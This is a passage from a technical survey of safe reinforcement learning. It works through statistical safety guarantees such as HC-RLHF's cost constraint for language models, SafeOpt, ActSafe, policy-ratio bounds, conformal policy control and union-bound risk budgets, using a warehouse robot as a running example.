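*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with scores that reflect people's preferences. The model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action.

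HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method called Safe RLHF. In both methods, people judge which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. Both use the helpfulness judgements to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and the harm judgements to train a cost model, which scores harm. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets this limit.

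HC-RLHF adds a margin to the limit during the candidate search. The search maximises reward subject to

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the user's threshold, normally zero. K gets larger as δ gets smaller, and it gets smaller as the training batches and the safety set grow. This pessimism is there because the search evaluates the model on the candidate data again and again, and so tends to become overconfident about passing. Chittepu and colleagues set the size of K by experiment. The guarantee does not depend on it, because an overconfident search only produces candidates that fail the test more often.

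For the test, the finished model responds to m fresh prompts and the cost model scores each response. With τ = 0, the upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

U = (average cost) + t × s / √m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a number that depends on δ and m. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, which makes t about 1.28. If s were 5, the margin would be about 0.10. A model with an average score of −0.50 would then have a bound of −0.40 and pass, while one with an average of −0.05 would have a bound of +0.05 and fail.

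The formula is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for 4,000 scores, but it can fail badly when harm is rare and extreme. For example, suppose a model's responses all score −1, except for one in 10,000 that scores 20,000. The true average is about +1, which is unsafe. But there is a 67 percent chance that the 4,000 test responses include no extreme one, in which case every score is −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. The chance of wrongly passing is therefore at least 67 percent instead of 10.

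Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test. The inequality does not require a normal distribution, but the user has to know the lowest and highest possible costs. If costs could range from −20 to 20, the margin for 4,000 prompts would be 0.68, almost seven times the margin in the t-test example. Both versions of the guarantee also require prompts after release to follow the same distribution as the test prompts.

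Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small open models. In one experiment they ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, using resampled data sets of 1,000 prompts, and it never returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the zero-failure formula gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5 percent, just under the promised 10 percent. The trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

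Another experiment trained LLaMA3.2-3B at five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, with one trial at each. HC-RLHF produced a model that met the threshold every time. Safe RLHF met the three more lenient thresholds but missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

A GPT-4 model also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the cost model classified responses as safe or harmful.

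| Model | More helpful than Safe RLHF (win / lose) | More harmless than Safe RLHF (win / lose) | HC-RLHF responses that the cost model classified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | not reported | not reported | 98–99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% / 29% | 49% / 33% | 97–98% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 55% / 30% | 46% / 29% | 99% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. HC-RLHF was therefore better on both measures, though the judge preferred the Safe RLHF response on roughly three prompts in ten.

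The guarantee's main limitation is that it bounds only the average output of a learned cost model. As the last column shows, a model can pass while 1 to 3 percent of its responses are harmful by the cost model's own standard. For example, if the cost model scores 99 responses at −1 and one at +50, the average is −0.49, which is well within the limit.

The zero point of the cost scale is also uncertain. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, using a formula that depends on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the fit to the human judgements unchanged but could make a passing model fail. Safe RLHF helps to fix the zero point with extra training terms that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. The cost model can also be wrong about particular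 responses, especially the unusual ones that optimisation tends to find.

A company can instead test how often its model causes harm. It could have people label each test response as harmful or not, and define g as the harmful share minus a limit. If none of 4,000 responses were labelled harmful, the company could state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,300 of the model's responses are harmful by its labellers' judgment.

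### The share of released policies that are unsafe

In the earlier example of 1,000 tested policies, the share of certified policies that were unsafe depended both on δ and on what proportion of the tested policies were unsafe. The same is true of the policies a Seldonian algorithm releases, because the proof by Chittepu and colleagues bounds only the probability that a candidate is unsafe and passes the test.

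Suppose a fraction u of all candidates are unsafe, an unsafe candidate passes with probability α, and a safe one passes with probability β. Then, by Bayes' rule, the fraction of released policies that are unsafe is

uα / (uα + (1 − u)β).

The guarantee keeps α, the chance that an unsafe policy passes the test, at or below δ, but it does not limit u, the share of candidates that are unsafe. A company with a poor training method might produce 1,000 candidate policies, 990 of them unsafe. If each unsafe candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing, the company releases 49.5 unsafe policies on average. If 8 of the 10 safe candidates also pass, it releases an average of 57.5 policies, and 86 percent of them are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because only 4.95 percent of the 1,000 candidates led to an unsafe release.

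This is a worst case, because it assumes every unsafe candidate is only just over the limit. A robot with a q of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-shift test, but the chance falls to 0.24 percent at a q of 2 percent and to about 1 in 5 million at a q of 5 percent. Most unsafe robots that pass will therefore be near the limit. A company that knows its bad policies tend to be very bad has much less to worry about than the 86 percent figure suggests.

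If the company does not know this, it can run a longer test. Suppose the 990 unsafe robots all have a q of 1 percent, and the 10 safe ones each have an 80 percent chance of 299 clean shifts. Requiring 811 clean shifts instead lets through an average of 0.3 unsafe robots and 5.5 safe ones, which lowers the unsafe share of releases to 5 percent. However, the test takes almost three times as long and rejects nearly half of the safe robots.

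The other remedy is to improve the candidates. If half of the 1,000 candidates were safe and the pass rates stayed at their original values, the company would release 25 unsafe policies and 400 safe ones, an unsafe share of 6 percent. The pessimistic search in HC-RLHF therefore has a second benefit. It makes safe candidates more common, which can lower the unsafe share of released models even though δ stays the same. A buyer who wants to estimate that share should ask the developer how many candidates it tested and how many failed.

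## Keeping the guarantee while the policy is still learning

The tests in the previous section certify a fixed policy, so a warehouse robot that keeps learning after its release would need another 299 clean shifts after every update. For one robot working three shifts a day, certifying 100 updates would take 27 years. A robot with an unsafe policy can also hit people during the test. To let the robot learn among staff, engineers need some assurance about each new policy before the robot uses it.

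### Why learning endangers safety

A robot learns what an action does by trying it. Suppose the warehouse has a ramp that the robot has never used. The ramp may be sound, or it may collapse under the robot's weight and drop it onto the people below. Until the robot drives onto the ramp, its data look the same in both cases, so it is equally likely to try the ramp in either case. If the engineers require the chance of a fall to be at most δ in both cases, the robot can try the ramp with probability at most δ, even if the ramp is sound and would halve delivery times.

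An algorithm cannot explore safely without some assumption that connects the actions it has not tried to the ones it has. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem ill-posed without such assumptions. One common choice is to assume that similar actions have similar results, so that a robot can move outwards in small steps from behaviour known to be safe. Another is to limit how far a new policy may depart from an old one with a good record. Both approaches need safe behaviour to start from.

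### SafeOpt: exploring inside a set believed safe

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015 for tuning systems where a bad setting could do damage. Researchers have since used it and its variants to tune robot controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

Suppose the engineers want to tune how hard the robot brakes, on a scale x from 0 to 10. If it brakes too gently it stops late, and if it brakes too hard it skids. Let f(x) be the gap, in metres, that the robot leaves when it stops for a person. The engineers want the setting with the largest gap, and they never want to try one whose gap is below a limit h of 0.5 metres. They don't know f, and each trial gives them a slightly inaccurate measurement of it. SafeOpt proceeds as follows:

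1. Start from at least one setting that the engineers already know to be safe, such as x = 4.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives an estimate μ(x) of the gap at every setting, along with an uncertainty σ(x) that is small near settings the robot has tried and larger elsewhere.
3. Draw a confidence band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f lies inside the band at every setting and after every trial.
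4. Expand the safe set. SafeOpt assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply f can change. If ℓ(x) is the lower edge of the band at a safe setting x, a new setting x′ joins the safe set when ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.
5. Choose the next trial from two groups of safe settings, those that might turn out to be the best and those that might prove further settings safe. SafeOpt tries whichever has the widest band, then returns to step 2.

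Suppose the lower edge of the band at x = 4 is 1.1 metres, and changing the braking setting by one unit changes the gap by at most 0.4 metres. A setting 1.5 units away must have a gap of at least 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 metres, so the safe set grows to cover all settings from 2.5 to 5.5.

If the true f lies inside the band, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h, so every setting that SafeOpt adds is safe. The true f lies outside the band with probability at most δ over the measurement noise, so the guarantee also fails with probability at most δ.

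The guarantee covers the value of f at each setting the robot tries. If f is an average gap, the robot can still stop too close to someone on a particular occasion. SafeOpt also searches only for the best setting it can reach safely. If the largest gap were at x = 9 and settings around 7 were unsafe, SafeOpt would never reach it. The algorithm also needs a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters to tune at once.

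### ActSafe: the same idea for unknown dynamics

A policy that steers a robot from camera images has too many parameters for a grid. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, applies the approach to a model of the robot's dynamics, which describe how its state changes after each action. The algorithm assumes that the cost of each state and action is known, and it learns the dynamics from experience.

ActSafe keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data collected so far. It allows a policy only if its worst-case cost, the highest expected cost of an episode under any of these models, is within the limit d. In the first phase, it runs the allowed policy that visits the states and actions where the models are most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, so worst-case costs fall and more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the allowed policy with the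 highest reward.

As and colleagues argue that the first phase is necessary because an agent that maximizes only reward may not expand its safe set. If the best policy lies outside the initial set, an agent that doesn't expand the set would never find it.

The ActSafe paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most d. As with Zheng and Ratliff's guarantee, the limit applies to an average. The paper also proves that ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach, but the number of episodes in the proof contains a factor of T⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for a 1,000-move shift.

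In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with the average model instead of the least favourable one did incur costs. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

As and colleagues also built a version for camera images, which replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It violated the constraints much less than the algorithms they compared it with. But it has no proof of safety, and it began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing enforced the limit. For the warehouse robot, that would be 200 shifts, which it would have to complete in a simulator or an empty building.

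### The roughness bound that the proofs need

The proofs for SafeOpt and ActSafe both depend on a confidence band that contains the unknown function. In SafeOpt, the multiplier β is the sum of an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm and a term that allows for measurement noise and grows as δ shrinks.

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a collection of functions built by adding together bumps of a fixed shape. The shape comes from a kernel k(x, x′), which in the usual case equals 1 when two settings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A function made of bumps with heights a₁, a₂, … centred at x₁, x₂, … has a norm given by

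‖f‖² = the sum over all i and j of aᵢ × aⱼ × k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm is large for functions that change abruptly. Among functions that equal +1 at one setting and −1 at another, the smallest squared norm is 2/(1 − k), where k is the kernel's value for the two settings. If the settings are far apart, k is close to 0 and the smallest norm is about 1.4. If they are so close that k = 0.99, it is about 14. Assuming a bound on the norm therefore means assuming that the function is not too rough, and if that assumption is false, the band may be too narrow.

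*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that practitioners have no way to work out this bound. There are many formulas for the norm, but most need exact values of the function. Calculations from a finite number of points generally give lower bounds, and safety requires an upper one. Other formulas describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but does not let engineers calculate B from what they know about brakes. They cannot find B by trial and error either, because the trials have to be safe.

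Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of avoided the problem by setting β to a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, but the theorem no longer applies to these programs. To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and fitted Gaussian processes to 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27 percent of cases on average.

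They then ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety limit towards the function's maximum, as a share of the distance between them. LoSBO is their own alternative to SafeOpt.

| Algorithm | Runs that never began exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
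| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The row for B = 2.5 shows why an average can mislead. The average of 0.86 percent is below the researchers' δ of 1 percent, but the theorem covers each function separately, and an engineer with the worst function would see an unsafe run more than 13 percent of the time.

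The table also shows why the engineers can't just choose a very large B. When B was twice the correct value, the band was so wide that about two-thirds of runs never began exploring. Even with a correct B, the algorithm can still be unsafe if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues found safety violations when they gave the algorithm the true norm but used a kernel with bumps four times too wide.

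ActSafe needs a similar bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics, so the objection applies to its theorem too. For an engineer judging either guarantee, how the bound B was obtained matters more than the value of δ.

### Replacing the bound or estimating it

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) by Fiedler and colleagues does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, as SafeOpt already does, and a known limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at x gives a measurement y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set when

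y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose the robot's measured gap at x = 4 is 1.2 metres and the measurement is never off by more than 0.1 metres. The true gap is then at least 1.1 metres, and with L = 0.4 the safe settings again run from 2.5 to 5.5. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next. A poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so engineers can adjust β freely. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and has no δ.

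In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the search will reach the best setting available. LoSBO did well in the experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore some unusual functions properly.

The guarantee also depends on L and E being correct. If one unit of braking could change the gap by 0.8 metres instead of 0.4, the true gap at x = 5.5 might be 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1 metres, meaning the robot hits the person. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary for control engineers, suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. This is an improvement because an engineer can reason about how quickly a braking distance changes. Estimating L from trials would bring back the old difficulty, since those trials would have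 to be safe before anyone knew L.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the RKHS norm and try to estimate it from data. They generate many random functions that pass through the measurements, apart from noise, and calculate the norm of each. Their bound on the norm is the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. It tightens with more data, falling from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50 for test functions with a true norm of 1.

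The method assumes that the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially when the function is very rough and there are few measurements. They prove that, under this assumption, their estimate is likely to exceed the true norm, but they leave proving that the whole algorithm is safe to later work.

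Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supplied that proof the following year in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They estimate the norm by ranking the norms of 1,000 random functions and choosing a value near the top. With the parameters in their experiments, the theorem gives 99 percent confidence that the algorithm stays safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 percent. In a check on 200 functions, the estimated norm was too low twice. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe.

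The new proof assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a Bayesian prior. SafeOpt's original guarantee holds for every function whose norm is below B, whereas theirs holds for a function typical of the ones their program generates. A brake that works smoothly up to some strength and then suddenly skids may not be typical. Measurements taken below that strength would look smooth, and so would many of the random functions drawn through them.

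Tokmak and colleagues object in turn that the limits on slope and noise that LoSBO needs are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. The objection is fair if both the constant and the norm have to be estimated from data. But an engineer can often limit the slope of a braking curve from the physics of the brake, and nobody has shown how to derive a limit on an RKHS norm this way. Where such a physical limit exists, LoSBO gives the stronger guarantee.

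### Limiting how far a policy can move

Engineers who have a policy with a good safety record can use that record to limit the risk of a new policy. They do not need to know how smooth the environment is, but the policies must choose actions at random with known probabilities.

Let π_old be the old policy and q_old its chance of a violation during a run of T steps. The probability of a particular trajectory under a policy π is

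μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …,

where μ is the distribution of starting states and the product continues for T actions. Now suppose that the new policy never makes any action more than r times as likely as the old policy does, in any state:

π_new(a | s) ≤ r × π_old(a | s).

Divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The starting and transition probabilities cancel, because the environment is the same. What remains is a product of T ratios, each at most r, so the new policy makes the trajectory at most r^T times as likely. Adding up all the trajectories that contain a violation gives

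q_new ≤ r^T × q_old.

The engineers can calculate r from the two policies without running the new one or knowing the transition probabilities. But the bound on the violation probability grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over 100 steps, r = 1.01 multiplies the bound by 2.7, and r = 1.1 multiplies it by about 13,800. Over the warehouse robot's 1,000-move shift, even r = 1.01 gives a factor of about 21,000. To be sure that a change at most doubles q, the engineers would have to keep r below 1.0007. If the old policy takes an action 10 percent of the time, the new one could then take it at most 10.007 percent of the time.

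The true increase is usually far smaller than r^T. It reaches r^T only if the new policy raises the probability of every action in the violating trajectories by the full factor r, and most collisions depend on only a few moves. The engineers can get a smaller bound by changing the policy only in certain places, because steps where the two policies act identically contribute a ratio of 1. If the new policy differs only at the loading dock, where the robot makes at most ten moves per shift, r = 1.1 gives a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

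### Safe Policy Ratio

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) turned this inequality into a training method called *SPoRt* (Safe Policy Ratio). They first run the old policy many times to get an upper bound on q_old, using the same kind of calculation as the tests in the previous section. They then choose r so that r^T × q_old stays within an acceptable limit. Whenever the new policy proposes a distribution over actions that breaks the ratio limit, the program replaces it with the closest distribution that satisfies it. The agent never acts on a distribution that breaks the ratio limit, so the bound also covers its behaviour during training.

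Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. To keep the exponent small, they made the robot choose an action a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run length to 21 steps. About 10,000 runs of the old policy gave a bound of 0.009 on its chance of failure, with a δ of one in ten million.

Even so, the bound reached 1 when r was only about 1.25, and a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. At r = 1.12, the bound on failure was about 10 percent, and the average run had shortened from 14.0 steps to about 13.7. On paper, the engineers would accept a risk limit more than ten times higher for a robot that is 2 percent faster.

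Tests of the new policies gave much lower upper bounds on risk, around 0.025 from 1,000 runs over the same range of r. The unchanged old policy had about the same bound in this shorter test, so the figure mostly reflects the smaller number of runs. The gap between 0.025 and 1 shows how pessimistic r^T can be, but the robot had to run the new policy to get the smaller figure.

The researchers also compared two ways of producing the new policy. The first policy learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and they applied the limit afterward. The second learned with the limit in place throughout. At r = 100, which is far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, training under the limit still made the policy safer. The first policy's average path crossed the hazard, while the second policy had a test bound of about 0.025.

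### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the old policy's records to estimate the new policy's risk without assuming the worst at every step. The method starts with a safe policy and an untested optimised policy. It combines them by capping each action's probability under the optimised policy at b times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. As b increases, the combined policy shifts from the safe policy to the optimised one.

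Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between a fast route through a busy aisle and a slow route around it. The safe policy takes the fast route on 10 percent of trips, and the optimised policy would take it on 80 percent. With b = 1, the method cuts the fast route from 80 percent to 10 and leaves the slow route at 20. After rescaling, the robot takes the fast route on a third of its trips.

To choose b, the method reweights past trips. For example, the records might contain 1,000 trips under the safe policy, with 5 collisions on 100 fast trips and 1 collision on 900 slow ones. If the new policy will take the fast route three times as often, each fast trip counts three times and each slow trip counts a little less than once. Because the next trip is unknown, the method also adds an imaginary trip that has the largest possible weight and ends in a collision. It then raises b from its lowest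 value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the user's tolerance.

With a tolerance of 2 percent per trip, the robot in this example could take the fast route on up to 32 percent of trips. Without the imaginary trip, the figure would be 39 percent.

The method uses the same records to choose a policy and to judge it, which would normally make the chosen policy look safer than it is. Prinster and colleagues account for this selection in their theorem, which limits the expected loss of the policy the method actually chooses:

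expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here α is the tolerance, B is now the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. With α = 0.02, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 3 percent. A method sensitive to single records can therefore exceed its tolerance by a wide margin.

They tested the ideas in three settings:

- **Medical questions.** A program split answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The aim was to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment used a related method that adjusts the confidence threshold instead of a policy.
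- **Choosing training data.** A learner selected examples from three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, while trying to avoid examples that the researchers had marked as off limits. The method kept violations at the 20 percent target and reduced prediction error. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80 percent. The method kept the share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

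An invalid sequence only wastes an attempt, so a 60 percent tolerance is reasonable there. The experiments show that the method can keep an average near a target, but they do not test it at the low failure rates that a robot working among people would need.

The theorem has no δ because it averages over the records as well as future cases, so an unlucky set of records can still lead to an unsafe policy. The theorem's exact weights also take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The method avoids the factor r^T by treating each decision separately and counting a whole answer or sequence as one action. If the engineers treated a 1,000-move shift as one action, its weight would be a product of 1,000 ratios, and a few records could dominate the estimate.

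### Actions that cannot be undone

Most of these methods assume that the agent can start again. SafeOpt tries one setting after another, and ActSafe and Safe Policy Ratio work in episodes. A robot that drives off the loading dock may not be able to start another episode, and the PAC-MDP mistake bounds discussed earlier do not rule out such a fall.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) lets the agent learn about a dangerous action from a similar one that is harmless. The user supplies the analogies as limits on how much the results of two state-action pairs can differ. For example, if the floor at the edge of the dock is the same as the floor in an open part of the warehouse, the robot can practise braking in the open area and use the results to work out how it would slide near the edge.

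The agent starts with a small set of state-action pairs known to be safe. It adds another pair only when its data and the analogies show that it could take the action and still return to the known set by a safe route. With high probability, the agent never takes an unsafe action, and it makes only a polynomial number of poor choices compared with the best safe policy. The guarantee depends on the analogies being accurate, so if there is oil on the floor near the dock, practice elsewhere will make the robot overconfident there.

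*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) has the agent rely on an adviser. The agent has a finite list of possible models of its environment, some of which may contain traps, which are states that permanently reduce what it can achieve. When an action might lead to a trap under a model that is still plausible, the agent lets the adviser decide and observes the result. It needs to ask less often as it rules out models.

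The adviser only has to avoid traps and choose a best action with at least some small probability, so that the agent eventually sees good actions it would not have tried on its own. Kosoy proved that, under these conditions, the agent's expected loss compared with the best policy becomes negligible as its planning horizon grows. The proof covers only finite numbers of models, states and actions.

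For the warehouse robot, the adviser might be an employee who takes over the controls at the unfamiliar ramp. If the employee knows the ramp is sound and drives the robot across it, the robot learns that it can use the ramp without having to risk trying it on its own. The method does not help if the employee knows no more about the ramp than the robot does.

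## Adding up failure probability over time

Most guarantees for learning robots cover a single decision, trial or episode, but a company that runs a robot all year needs to know how these small risks add up. Suppose each move of the warehouse robot has a probability p = 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) of ending in a collision. The engineers want to know the probability of at least one collision in a shift of 1,000 moves, and in ten shifts.

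### The union bound

The union bound gives an upper limit without any assumption about how collisions on different moves are related. The proof is short:

1. Let N be the number of collisions in T moves, and let p_t be the chance of a collision on move t. The expected value of N is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T, because averages add up even when the events depend on each other.
2. Whenever there is at least one collision, N is at least 1. The expected value of N is therefore at least as large as the chance of one or more collisions.
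3. It follows that Pr(at least one collision in T moves) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T, which equals T × p when every move has the same risk.

For one shift, the upper bound on the probability of at least one collision is 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1. For ten shifts it is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. T × p is still the expected number of collisions, even when it exceeds 1, so over 50 shifts the engineers should expect five on average.

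The gap between the bound and the true probability is the expected number of collisions after the first one. It depends on how collisions cluster:

| How collisions occur | Chance of at least one in 1,000 moves | In 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in the period | 10% | 100% |
| Independently | 9.5% | 63% |
| In blocks of ten moves, all or none | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| On every move or on none | 0.01% | 0.01% |

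The last row might describe a robot whose camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that makes every move end in a collision. The total probability of a collision then stays at p, however many moves the robot makes. The expected number of collisions is the same in every row. When failures are rare and unrelated, the union bound is only slightly above the true probability, but it can be far too high when they share a cause.

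### Errors in estimates and accidents

Researchers use the union bound to add up both the chances that an estimate is wrong and the chances of an accident. The two sums look similar but have very different consequences.

Suppose a learning algorithm computes a million confidence intervals, and they must all be correct together with δ = 0.05. It is enough for each one to fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000,000. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ), so each interval becomes wider by a factor of

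√(ln(20,000,000) / ln(20)) ≈ 2.4.

The algorithm could also keep the original width by collecting 5.6 times as much data.

The chance of an accident is much harder to reduce. To keep the chance of a collision over a million moves to at most 5 percent, the union bound requires p, the probability of a collision on each move, to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. With more data, the engineers could estimate p more precisely, but this would not reduce it. To reduce it, they have to change what the robot does, for example by making it drive more slowly.

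Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) prove in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their agent never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. The agent, such as a rover on Mars, knows exactly where each action leads but not which places are safe, so δ only has to cover the chance that noisy measurements mislead it. The number of states affects the allowance for noise only through a logarithm. With about 100 measurements near a state, going from 100 states to a million widens that allowance by about 37 percent. If the rover's wheels could slip at random, every step near a hazard would carry its own risk, and the proof would no longer cover an endless run.

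The guarantee by Mestres and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ over K policy updates, where Kδ̄ is also a sum of the probabilities of estimation errors. Extending the guarantee to more updates requires relatively few extra trial runs per update, because the number needed grows only with ln(1/δ̄). Compared with 100 updates, keeping 95 percent confidence over 2,000 updates takes at most a third more trial runs per update, and keeping it over a million takes about twice as many.

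The accidents in those trial runs need to be counted separately. In the earlier example, each policy could fail in up to 1.2 percent of runs, so 100 updates with 1,000 trial runs each could include 1,200 failures. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies for a humanoid robot and a drone in simulation, where a failure hurts nobody.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, combines both kinds of risk in a bound for driving. The algorithm forecasts traffic conditions and uses them to predict the car's clearance over the next n steps. Let α be the chance that the forecast misses the true conditions, and η the chance that the clearance at a given step is smaller than predicted. Over T steps, Tomashevskiy bounds the chance of any violation by

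(T/n) × (α + nη),

with T/n rounded up. For n = 10, α = 0.01, η = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000, this comes to 1.01, which guarantees nothing.

The formula counts the probability of a bad forecast 100 times. Tomashevskiy assumes that traffic conditions stay the same throughout an episode, so if all 1,000 steps belong to one episode and use one forecast, a bad forecast is a single error. Counting its probability once gives α + Tη, or 0.02.

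### Dividing a risk budget

The union bound does not require every step to have the same risk. If the engineers want q to be at most 1 percent, they could split it equally and allow each of the 1,000 moves a risk of 10⁻⁵. But suppose 950 of the moves are in empty aisles, where the robot can easily keep the risk of each move to 10⁻⁷. Their risks add up to less than 0.01 percent, so the other 50 moves can each have a risk of almost 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 20 times the equal share.

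A planner can find such a division by starting with equal shares, working out the best plan, moving unused risk to the steps that are at their limit, and repeating. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) cites this iterative risk allocation as a way to make the union bound less conservative.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a risk budget to decide when a safe backup policy should take over. Before each action, their program estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If that risk exceeds the step's share ε_t of the total budget ε, the backup policy acts instead. The shares must add up to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli call the equal share ε/T "typically overly conservative".

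Equal shares are impossible when a run has no end, because any fixed share eventually exceeds the budget. The usual solution is to give step t a share of

6ε / (π²t²).

These shares add up to exactly ε, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The same series can divide a confidence parameter δ among an endless sequence of estimates. For a total of 0.05:

| Step | Share of the total | Width of a confidence interval, relative to one that uses all of δ |
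|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 |

The series sets limits that are easy to meet for estimates, but for accidents it allows the robot a risk of only 3 in 100 million on its thousandth move, and less on every move after that. Few robots that work among people could meet such a limit.

When the program has to learn the transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli subtract a separate sum of error probabilities δ_t from their confidence. Their theorem uses the same δ_t at every step, so over an endless run the sum is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A user would have to shrink δ_t over time as well, which the table shows is feasible.

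They also describe a running budget, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each move the robot makes. If the budget is 1 percent and a move carries a risk of 0.4 percent, 0.6 percent remains. Subtracting all the future risk at every step would count the same risk repeatedly.

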